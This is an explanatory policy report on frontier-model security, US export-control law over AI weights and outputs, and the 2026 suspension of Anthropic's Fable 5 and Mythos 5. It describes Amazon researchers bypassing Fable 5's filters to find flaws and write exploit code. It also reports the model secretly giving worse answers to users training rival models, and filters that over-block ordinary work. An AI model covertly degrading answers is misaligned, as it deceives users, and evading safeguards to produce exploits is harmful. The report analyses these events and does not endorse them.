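To reach the higher levels, a company has to keep few copies of the weights, give very few employees access to them and treat its own staff as a possible threat. It can also limit how fast data leaves its machines. This slows theft without blocking text replies, which are tiny compared with the weights. A thief limited to ten megabits per second would need about 26 days to copy a secret model as large as the 2.8-terabyte Kimi file, which gives the company time to notice.

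There is little public evidence of how well companies protect their models, and much of it comes from the companies themselves. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it said the new measures should stop most criminal groups and corporate spies. It did not claim they would stop sophisticated insiders or state programmes aimed specifically at the company. This roughly matches RAND's third security level, except that it doesn't cover part of the insider threat. Anthropic's security may have improved since, but attackers also have better tools, as OpenAI's models can now break into AISI's hardened test network without help. Anthropic also sells Mythos models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so copies of the weights are presumably in more than one company's data centres. This helps Anthropic reach customers but makes it harder to follow RAND's advice to keep few copies.

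### Quick decisions by an interested party

Companies can change their access rules quickly. Within six months Anthropic went from hand-picking about 50 partners to taking applications from individuals with a paid account and a passport. The US government took 18 months to formally remove a licence rule for model weights that it had already abandoned. Companies can also make fine distinctions between users, for instance by letting a bank's testers write exploits while keeping the ordinary filters for the bank's other employees.

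But a company that controls access also has commercial interests. 9to5Mac's *Anthropic expands Glasswing as it promises public Claude Mythos-class model releases* (2026) notes that the June expansion came a day after Anthropic announced plans to go public. Four of the launch partners, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, had invested in Anthropic or agreed to. This doesn't prove that Anthropic chose badly, because those four companies also make or run much of the world's most important software, and a neutral body would probably have picked them too. Anthropic also gave up sales by withholding Mythos Preview from everyone else.

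Anthropic has a more direct conflict of interest in the market for security tools. It sells Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and now runs on Mythos 5.2. Other security companies that want to build competing products on the same models need Anthropic's permission. In October Anthropic was not yet considering such products. It now accepts applications for products whose customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output, but not for products that let customers write their own instructions. This restriction has a good security reason, since a customer who can instruct the model could use it to attack somebody. But requiring permission also lets Anthropic decide when and on what terms its competitors may enter the market.

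Anthropic's rules are hardest on people without a large institution behind them. An independent researcher can get Defense Access but not permission to develop exploits, however good their record. Universities may apply for the higher tiers, but none of the Red Team Access categories describes an academic research group. The closest is an organisation's in-house testing team, which must show evidence such as a security certificate, the cybersecurity section of an annual report or a bug-reward scheme that has run for a year. These requirements make it harder for a criminal to gain access through a fake consultancy, but they also mean that the people best placed to check Anthropic's claims about its models often need its approval to do so.

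In April Anthropic suggested that large security projects like Glasswing might eventually be best run by an independent body with members from companies and governments. Such a body could hear appeals from applicants a company had rejected. For now, under Anthropic's published procedure, those applicants can only reapply to Anthropic.

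## What can export-control law reach?

A company can turn away a customer for almost any reason, but the US government can force it to do so only under a power that Congress has granted. It is unclear how far that power extends to AI models. Congress passed the main law, the Export Control Reform Act, in 2018, before any company sold access to a large language model.

### How the licensing system works

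The Act puts the Commerce Department in charge of dual-use exports, and BIS sets out the details in the Export Administration Regulations. These cover goods, software and "technology", a legal term for information, such as a blueprint or a recipe for an alloy, that is needed to develop, produce or use something.

Most American exports do not need a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of sensitive items, each with its own code, and exporters must check the code against the destination, the buyer and the intended use to see whether they need a licence. Unlisted items generally need one only for embargoed countries and for certain banned buyers and uses. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications alongside BIS. Anyone who wilfully breaks the rules can go to prison for up to 20 years.

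The deemed-export rule applies to foreigners inside the United States, except permanent residents. It covers technology and source code (the form of a program that people write and read) but not object code (the form that a computer runs).

The regulations also exempt published material. An engineer can email a journal article to a colleague in Beijing without asking BIS.

BIS usually restricts a new item by publishing a rule. To act faster, it can send a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Just Security, 2026) explains that BIS has often used these letters to stop American firms from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. The letters are private, and a public rule often follows. The letters also avoid some of the usual checks.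 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that they do not need formal sign-off from the other three departments (S&P Global, 2026).

### The 2025 control on weights

In its last week in office, the Biden administration issued a rule called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Most of it concerned chips, but it also added model weights to the control list for the first time, under the code 4E091. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes a worldwide licence requirement for the weights of closed models trained on more than 10^26 operations (single additions or multiplications).

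The rule also extended American jurisdiction to weights that had never been in the United States, if a developer abroad trained a model above the threshold on advanced chips made with American technology. A company in Abu Dhabi that trained such a model on Nvidia chips could have needed permission from Washington to send the weights to a partner in Brazil. An exception eased the requirements for companies based in the United States and 18 partner countries.

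BIS exempted open-weight models, as Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* notes. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one, because there is little point in guarding a model when anyone can download a better one. A developer that needed a licence to send its weights to a single foreign laboratory could therefore avoid the requirement by publishing them for everyone, including the Chinese army. BIS was in effect relying on companies to keep their best models private for commercial reasons.

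### Why 10^26 operations?

There is a simple way to estimate how much computing a training run takes:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

For each token, training takes about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four more to work out how the weight should change. Training a model with 400 billion weights on 40 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold. With 50 trillion tokens, it takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations and the model needs a licence, though the extra text may have made it only slightly better.

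Some models use only some of their weights for each token, and only those active weights count toward the threshold. A model with about 104 billion active weights, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, could train on about 160 trillion tokens before crossing the threshold.

The threshold's main weakness is that developers keep getting more out of the same amount of computing, so a limit fixed in 2025 lets through stronger models each year. Developers can improve a model after the main training run, for example by fine-tuning it on a stronger model's answers, which adds little to the training total. That total also excludes the computing a model uses when it runs, which matters a great deal in long tasks such as breaking into AISI's hardened test network. The threshold does not account for what a model has learned either, though a small model trained on virus data could be more dangerous than a huge one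 trained on novels.

The threshold does have practical advantages. A developer can calculate training compute before training starts, when there is no model to test, and cannot lower the figure by making the model do badly on a test. Training compute is therefore a reasonable way to choose which models to examine, though it does not reliably show which ones are dangerous. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* describes the threshold as adjustable, so BIS had some room to correct it.

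### A rule that nobody enforced

BIS never found out how well the rule worked, because in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, it announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. It said the rule would have "stifled American innovation" and promised a replacement for the chip controls. It did not say whether it still regarded weights as controlled technology or whether it would restrict them in some other way.

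The rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations after this announcement, though many accounts treat the announcement as its end, and Rozenshtein dates the end even earlier, to President Trump's return to office. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. BIS should therefore have submitted the decision to Congress, but had not. The rule was not formally rescinded until November 2026, as the law firm Wiley reports in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

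When the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic in June 2026, the control list still had an entry for the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the department did not rely on it. The entry has since been removed. BIS may still be able to restrict weights by letter, because its letters can cover unlisted items.

### Are weights controlled technology?

Export-control law fits a model's weights better than anything else about it, because weights are information and nobody can run the model without them. Rozenshtein considers them the clearest case for export controls, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* agrees that giving someone access to them is probably a release of technology. BIS evidently regarded weights as technology in 2025, since it classified them under 4E091, where the E stands for technology.

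A reasonable objection is that weights look more like object code, because they are numbers that a machine processes and no person can read. That would matter to a developer's foreign staff in the United States, because the deemed-export rule does not cover object code. The regulations do list "models" among the forms that technology can take, but Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the word has been there since at least 1996, long before models of this kind existed.

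Even if the government is right about weights, this gives it little control over customers such as the Malaysian engineer, who never receive them.

### Are the answers controlled?

The answers do reach her. Suppose she asks for a working attack on the software that runs her factory's machines. If the reply contains information needed to develop or use a controlled hacking tool, it might be technology, and sending it to Malaysia would be an export in the ordinary sense.

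This approach targets the harm. The engineer could keep asking about production-line defects, since those answers would rarely involve a controlled item. But BIS would have to identify the item that a given answer helps with, and its test is strict. The regulations control technology that is "required" for an item, meaning the part peculiarly responsible for the features that put the item on the list. A general programming lesson would not qualify, and published information is exempt. The existing controls on hacking tools also exempt technical details shared to report a flaw or respond to an attack, which is much of what defenders want from a model.

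Nor can anyone classify an answer before the model writes it. A provider could screen each reply as it goes out, but the filters make many mistakes. Or the government could restrict the whole model because some of its answers might be controlled. Rozenshtein thinks a blanket ban on these grounds would depend on showing that the provider's filters do not work. Another difficulty, according to the Harvard essay, is that BIS has said potential access to technology is not a release of it.

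### Is using a model an export?

To restrict every foreign customer, whatever they ask the model, the government needs to make the broader claim that using a model over the internet is itself an export. For most of the past two decades, BIS took the opposite view of cloud software, and companies came to rely on the advisory opinions it published in 2009, 2011 and 2014. According to Wiley's summary, a company that let foreigners use software on an American server was not exporting it, provided that they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. BIS added in a 2016 rule that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, because the viewer may not learn how it works.

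A user of Fable 5 learns very little about how it works and never sees the weights or the source code. The government's best reply is that users can still obtain some of what the weights contain through distillation, which means training another model on Fable 5's outputs. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of copying its models in this way.

The Harvard essay answers with an analogy to object code. A skilled programmer can sometimes work backwards from object code to something like the source code, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover object code. By the essay's reasoning, if the chance of reverse engineering does not make sharing object code a controlled release, the chance of distillation should not make a chat with Fable one either. The analogy is more useful for a foreign student in Boston than for the engineer in Penang, because sending object code abroad is still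 an export. Distillation may also be much easier than recovering source code. However, it usually takes many questions, which is a reason to limit how many a customer can ask but a weak reason to treat a single question as an export.

BIS can change its position on remote use, since advisory opinions are not laws, but the change would be large. Mayer Brown warns that on a broad reading, any American company that sells AI tools over the internet might need licences for its foreign customers and for foreign staff who maintain its systems. BIS was more cautious in its November 2026 chip rule. Wiley concludes that the rule narrowed the agency's old position without overturning it.

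### Was the June 2026 order legal?

In a letter dated 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. According to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), he gave no reason but threatened criminal and civil penalties. Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter.

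One is a regulation on military intelligence, which lets BIS require a licence for any item under its jurisdiction if there is an unacceptable risk that military spies from certain countries, including China and Russia, will get it. Mayer Brown thinks this fear had a factual basis, given what was publicly known about the models' hacking abilities. But the order also covered Canadians and Japanese. The government could argue that a Chinese spy can pose as a customer from anywhere and that Anthropic had no way to tell. This is a fair point about Anthropic's identity checks, but a spy could just as easily use an American's account, and the order did not cover Americans.

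The other ground is a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It expressly mentions informing a company that it needs a licence, which helps the government. But the section concerns technologies that the government has identified through a process involving several agencies and public comment. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from Representative Sam Liccardo's office, four House members from both parties asked whether the department had followed that process. Kessler told Congress in July that there had been no interagency review and that an "is informed" letter did not need one. That may be true of such letters in general, but it does not clearly answer the members' question about emerging technologies.

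Both grounds also require the order to restrict something that counts as an export. The department had a reasonably strong case for restricting access by Anthropic's foreign employees who handle the weights. It might also have been able to restrict answers that help with controlled hacking tools, but Lutnick's letter named the two models as a whole and did not mention such tools. For everyone else, the order depended on the claim that remote use is an export, the weakest of the three arguments.

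Rozenshtein called the government's authority plausible, but he was writing on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The Harvard essay, which examines the letter's text, calls its legal backing "novel and uncertain". It also suggests that Anthropic could have used the exemption for published material, because the public could buy access to Fable. This defence seems less promising, because Anthropic sold access to Fable without publishing the model and never offered Mythos 5 to the general public.

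No other law is obviously better. The Treasury Department can already stop American firms from supplying some cloud services to Russia, under a statute that gives the president wide powers over foreign transactions in an emergency. But that statute protects the exchange of "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. The closest emergency order, on information technology, covers imports rather than exports.

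A court may never decide the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. It sued the government on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the 2018 Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026). The Act exempts these decisions from ordinary judicial review of federal agencies, so a challenger must show that the department had no such power or violated the Constitution. The department relaxed the controls a week after Legion sued (Fortune, 2026), which may have left the court with little to rule on.

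Few companies will ignore an order of doubtful legality when doing so could mean prison, so BIS can stop more in practice than the law clearly allows. Kessler said in July that AI companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not cooperate with the government before releasing a model.

### Bills to extend the law

Congress has considered giving BIS clearer powers. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026, by 369 votes to 22 according to The Lobby's page on the bill. The bill would let BIS regulate a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network if the Commerce Secretary finds that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The Commerce Department would have to keep two congressional committees informed of planned rules and their economic effects, but would not need their approval.

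The bill would settle much of the argument about remote use, but not whether a model is a controlled item, because it applies only to items already under the Act. Its supporters in the Senate, who introduced their own version in December 2025, said that the 2018 Act "does not explicitly address remote access". Critics of the June order cite the bill as evidence that BIS lacked the power it used. This is suggestive but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power that an agency already has. The House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee in January, and Congress Docket's record showed no further action as of June 2026.

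An earlier bill, the ENFORCE Act of 2024, dealt with AI models directly. It would have given BIS express authority, but no obligation, to control exports of certain AI systems, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *ENFORCE Act Bill Summary* (2024). The bill's sponsor, committee chairman Michael McCaul, said BIS "lacks the clear legal authority" to control such exports. WTTL's *AI Export Controls Act Clears House Committee* reports that the committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 3. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, and Congress had not passed a replacement when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

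BIS could make its policy clearer without waiting for Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that it publish the technical features that concern it under 0Y521, a temporary category for items without a permanent place on the control list. Every developer could then check its models against the same standard before release. BIS would still have to explain why a customer who only asks a model questions is receiving an export.

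## What happened when the US restricted two Anthropic models?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. They were one model with different filters, as were the later 5.2 versions. The public could use Fable 5, and a few Project Glasswing partners received the less restricted Mythos 5. By late Friday no customer could use either.

### From release to shutdown

In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The US government and the UK's AISI helped test the safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who says the company told the government several times about the planned release and met no objection.

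The first complaints were that Fable 5 blocked too much. In *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, Understanding AI judged its filters almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model. Anthropic had also made the model secretly give worse answers to people who wanted help training rival models. After an outcry, the company agreed to pass these requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and to tell users when it did so.

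Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, was also testing Fable 5. Its researchers bypassed the safeguards and got the model to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the problem on Thursday 11 June during a White House call about something else. Officials sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who was handling the threat that Mythos posed to banks. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models, not only Anthropic's. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

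An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic recalls a 1 pm phone call in which the government cited a "national security threat", offered no details, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The company kept them online. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm, by Anthropic's record, and Fable 5 was offline by about 10 pm. Some law firms, including HSF Kramer, say the written order allowed 90 minutes. But by Axios' account, the 90 minutes had run out almost three hours before the letter arrived, and the order itself took effect immediately.

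### Why Americans lost access too

Lutnick's order did not forbid Americans to use the two models, but the deemed-export rule applies to foreigners wherever they are, so Anthropic would have had to cut off a German student in Ohio as well as a customer in Berlin. Anthropic could guess a user's location from an internet address or a payment card, but could not determine the user's nationality from either. Nationality is even harder to check on business accounts, because the user may be the customer's employee or the customer's own customer, with whom Anthropic has never dealt.

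Giving even one foreign user access by mistake could have been a crime. If Anthropic had 50 million foreign users, a nationality check built overnight that caught 99.9 per cent of them would still have given 50,000 people access illegally. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone and left its other models running.

The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Officials had earlier considered barring foreign staff at American AI companies from frontier models, according to a report in The Information that Just Security cites. Outside testers lost access too. AISI was evaluating the two models at the time, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), so the order interrupted one of the few independent checks on the safeguards in dispute.

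Lutnick's reason for including Mythos 5 is less clear. The public had no access to it, and a way past Fable's filters matters little for a model that has fewer of them. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that suggests another motive. The administration had approved access to Mythos for 111 organisations, many of them abroad. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of links to China. Other outlets named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for the suspicion. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. According to the Post, the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Amazon's findings may therefore have given officials a reason to impose restrictions that some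 of them already wanted.

### How serious was the bypass?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's account on X the day after the order. He said the bypass defeated the guardrails that separated Fable from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos, and Rozenshtein quotes him as saying it allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks also said the government had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the flaw. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been "overly confident", and that none of this would have happened if the company had paused access.

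Anthropic disputed almost all of this. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that Friday, the company said it had seen the technique expose only a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. It argued that withdrawing a product on such grounds would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if regulators treated every developer the same way.

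Two weeks later Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight Chinese model, had all found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit code. Its first statement had not mentioned the exploit code, which may have been what alarmed officials most. But defenders use such code too, as Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) points out.

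The disagreement is partly about what a filter is for. Anthropic sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, and calls this buffer a safety margin. A minor jailbreak gets the user an answer inside the margin. A more serious one unlocks a particular kind of dangerous help, and a "universal" jailbreak unlocks a whole class of it. Anthropic considers Amazon's discovery minor, so in its view the filter failed to block something it did not really need to block. The company also said on 30 June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

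Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions normal defenders would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line". More than 100 security executives and experts asked the government to lift the order, according to an AP story carried in Broadband Breakfast's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions on Anthropic AI* (2026).

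Anthropic has the stronger argument on marginal risk, but its comparisons cover only the answers that Amazon's researchers happened to obtain. Officials could reasonably fear that a filter that had failed on an easy request would also fail on a dangerous one, especially as Anthropic had been warning since April about what models of this class could do. Anthropic replies that testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a general way to bypass them. This is fairly good evidence, though the company expects someone to find one eventually.

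Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic has described their view fairly, the department's own testers thought well of the safeguards that Lutnick had acted against.

The information outsiders would need to judge whether Sacks was right is not public. Lutnick's first letter cited the risk that foreign military spies would get the models, but Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details. The four House members who wrote to Lutnick on 18 June asked for the technical evaluations behind the order, any results for other companies' models, and the criteria for restoring access. They also asked whether officials had given Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the problem.

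### Was it retaliation?

Anthropic and the administration were already in court over a separate dispute. The Pentagon had wanted a contract that let it use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. After the talks failed, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled these measures unlawful, writing that national security "is not a blank check to punish and retaliate", as quoted in Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record for the measures "slim".

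That ruling concerned the Pentagon's measures, not the export controls. Sacks denied that the two were connected, but Reece (2026), a blogger who quoted his post, replied that the mistrust must have had some influence. Hegseth made the denial harder to believe by celebrating the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. The government also reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities, although an official told Axios that no other model was as dangerous as Mythos.

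There is also good evidence that the restrictions were not retaliation. The complaint came from one of Anthropic's largest investors, and the NSA also had concerns. The administration soon put pressure on Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, as well, and on 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners. The quarrel probably made officials less patient with Anthropic, but they had other reasons to act.

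### How the controls came off

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. Sacks had said the problem "should be easily resolved", but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had stalled. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan summarise, officials were insisting on guardrails that nobody could get around. Many security experts say no developer knows how to build such guardrails.

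The government eventually accepted less. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could provide Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. (Mayer Brown dates this letter a week after the first, but it came two weeks after.) Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) puts the list at more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies. On 30 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for both models.

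| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Approved US organisations, as Anthropic reconnected them |
| 1 July | The public again | Approved US organisations, with other partners to follow |

The government thus let the less restricted model, Mythos 5, back first. This makes sense if officials were mainly worried about who might be using the models, because they had a list of names for Mythos 5 and could never have one for Fable 5. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

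Anthropic did not immediately restore access to Mythos 5 for all previous users after 30 June. It said it was still coordinating with the US government to extend access to the rest of its Glasswing partners, both in the US and abroad. A foreign electricity company in the programme no longer needed a US licence to use Mythos 5, but it still had to wait for Anthropic and the government to agree.

### What Anthropic agreed to

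Lutnick's final letter lists three commitments by Anthropic, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026): to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for present and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic went further in its own announcement. For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it promised to give government testers early access to the model and its safeguards, with help from its engineers. It also promised to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, set aside computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

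Some of this was already happening, since Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years. Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use and how easily others could find it. Anthropic's evidence suggests that Amazon's discovery would score low on the first measure. If the government had accepted such a scale in early June, the two sides could at least have debated the discovery's score.

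The technical fix was a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. It also flags more innocent requests during ordinary programming. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says could find the same flaws. A user who tried the technique again might get much the same help from the older model, so the filter probably didn't make anyone much safer, though it may have reassured officials.

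### Legion's lawsuit

Anthropic negotiated over the export controls and did not sue, but its customer Legion LegalTech sued. Legion makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, and its Canadian developers could not do their jobs without the model. In its complaint, Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and argued that a company could not recover what it lost during a suspension. It asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime.

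Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Shutzer, one of the Spencer Fane lawyers who represented Legion, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", a question no court answered.

Negotiating was probably quicker for Anthropic than suing. It had sued over the Pentagon's measures on 9 March, and Judge Lin ruled more than five months later. Few companies could leave their best product off the market for that long. An agency that uses an emergency order can therefore get what it wants before a judge decides whether the order was legal.

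### What the shutdown cost

The government went from Amazon's warning to a worldwide shutdown in about a day, then took 18 days to lift the order. That is fast for a government, as a Commerce Department spokesman said, but it was a long time for a company whose product had stopped working.

The order was far broader than the problem. The dispute was about a small set of security questions, but the Malaysian engineer could no longer ask Fable 5 about defects on her production line. She could still use Anthropic's older models. The eventual remedy, a filter that sends certain questions to another model, was much narrower. Anthropic could perhaps have offered a cruder version on the Friday afternoon by sending every security question to Opus 4.8, but it would have needed to know what the government was worried about, and it says nobody told it.

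Only some of the harm can be measured. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s $2trn IPO is priced below what AI stocks already fetch* reports that two investors told the Financial Times the ban slowed Anthropic's revenue growth in June before a rebound. Smaller customers may have suffered more. Spencer Fane notes that the government imposed and lifted the controls without notifying the businesses that depended on the models. It adds that an ordinary service credit is inadequate for an outage this long, yet the outage was too short to let customers end most contracts. The firm advises customers to write a clause on government shutdowns into their contracts and have a second model ready, which is sensible even though the firm has an interest in saying so.

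The government did gain earlier access to future models and showed every developer what it could do. It may also have prevented some attacks, but if Anthropic's comparisons are right, anyone who wanted the help described in Amazon's report could have got it from another model throughout those 18 days.

Lutnick also reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", but he did not define either condition or provide for a hearing or an appeal. By October, Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that government actions could reduce its revenue and damage its relationships with customers (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026).

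## Who should decide whether a new model is released?

The Commerce Department acted against Fable 5 three days after its release. President Trump had signed an order on 2 June 2026, a week before the release, that was meant to let officials examine such models earlier. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is only three pages long, and people still disagree about what it created.

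### What the executive order set up

Much of the order concerns cyber defence. Trump told agencies to secure their own networks and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate.

Section 3 of the order, which deals with new models, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to create classified tests of hacking ability and to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models are covered, after consulting officials from the White House, CISA and the Pentagon. Only hacking ability counts, so the order would not cover a model that could guide somebody through making a biological virus but was poor at breaking into computers.

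The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose trusted partners, the organisations that get a model before others.

The order counts the government's 30 days back from the day the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", though many accounts describe them as 30 days before public release. If partners were due to get a model on 1 October and the public on 1 November, officials could have it from 1 September, two months before the public. The order sets no limit on how long the partner stage may last. A rejected draft from May would have allowed the government up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security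 Executive Order* (2026).

Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new AI models. The disclaimer limits only what Section 3 authorises, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, so the Commerce Department could impose export controls on Anthropic ten days later without breaching the order. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company unhappy with its review could not sue under it.

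### GPT-5.6 as the first test

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was nearly ready while officials were still designing the framework. The White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to give it first to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 24 June and wanted to be sure all relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model.

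Officials had some reason to look closely. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that the strongest version was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of building exploits, using about a third as much output. When OpenAI tried it on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found flaws and some parts of an attack but did not assemble a complete one by itself. OpenAI rated it below the company's "Critical" threshold.

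The limited preview began on 26 June. OpenAI wrote that it had shared its partners' participation with the government, which could mean anything from sending officials a list to letting them remove names from it. In the same announcement, the company objected that such a process should not become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and foreign partners, among others.

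CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, then ran further tests while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light. OpenAI released the model to the public two days later, 13 days after the preview began. A White House official disputed that description. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said in Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), adding that companies alone decide when to release their models and how widely.

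Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but did not describe any of them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*). He approved of government testing as long as the process was "understandable, fair and quick". The GPT-5.6 review was reasonably quick, but unless outsiders know what OpenAI changed, they cannot judge whether the review was fair or made the model any safer.

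### The August framework

The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August White House staff went through the final version with selected companies. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the participants.

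The White House did not publish the AI review framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked it to do so in September. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction would matter to Britain's AISI, which tests American models.

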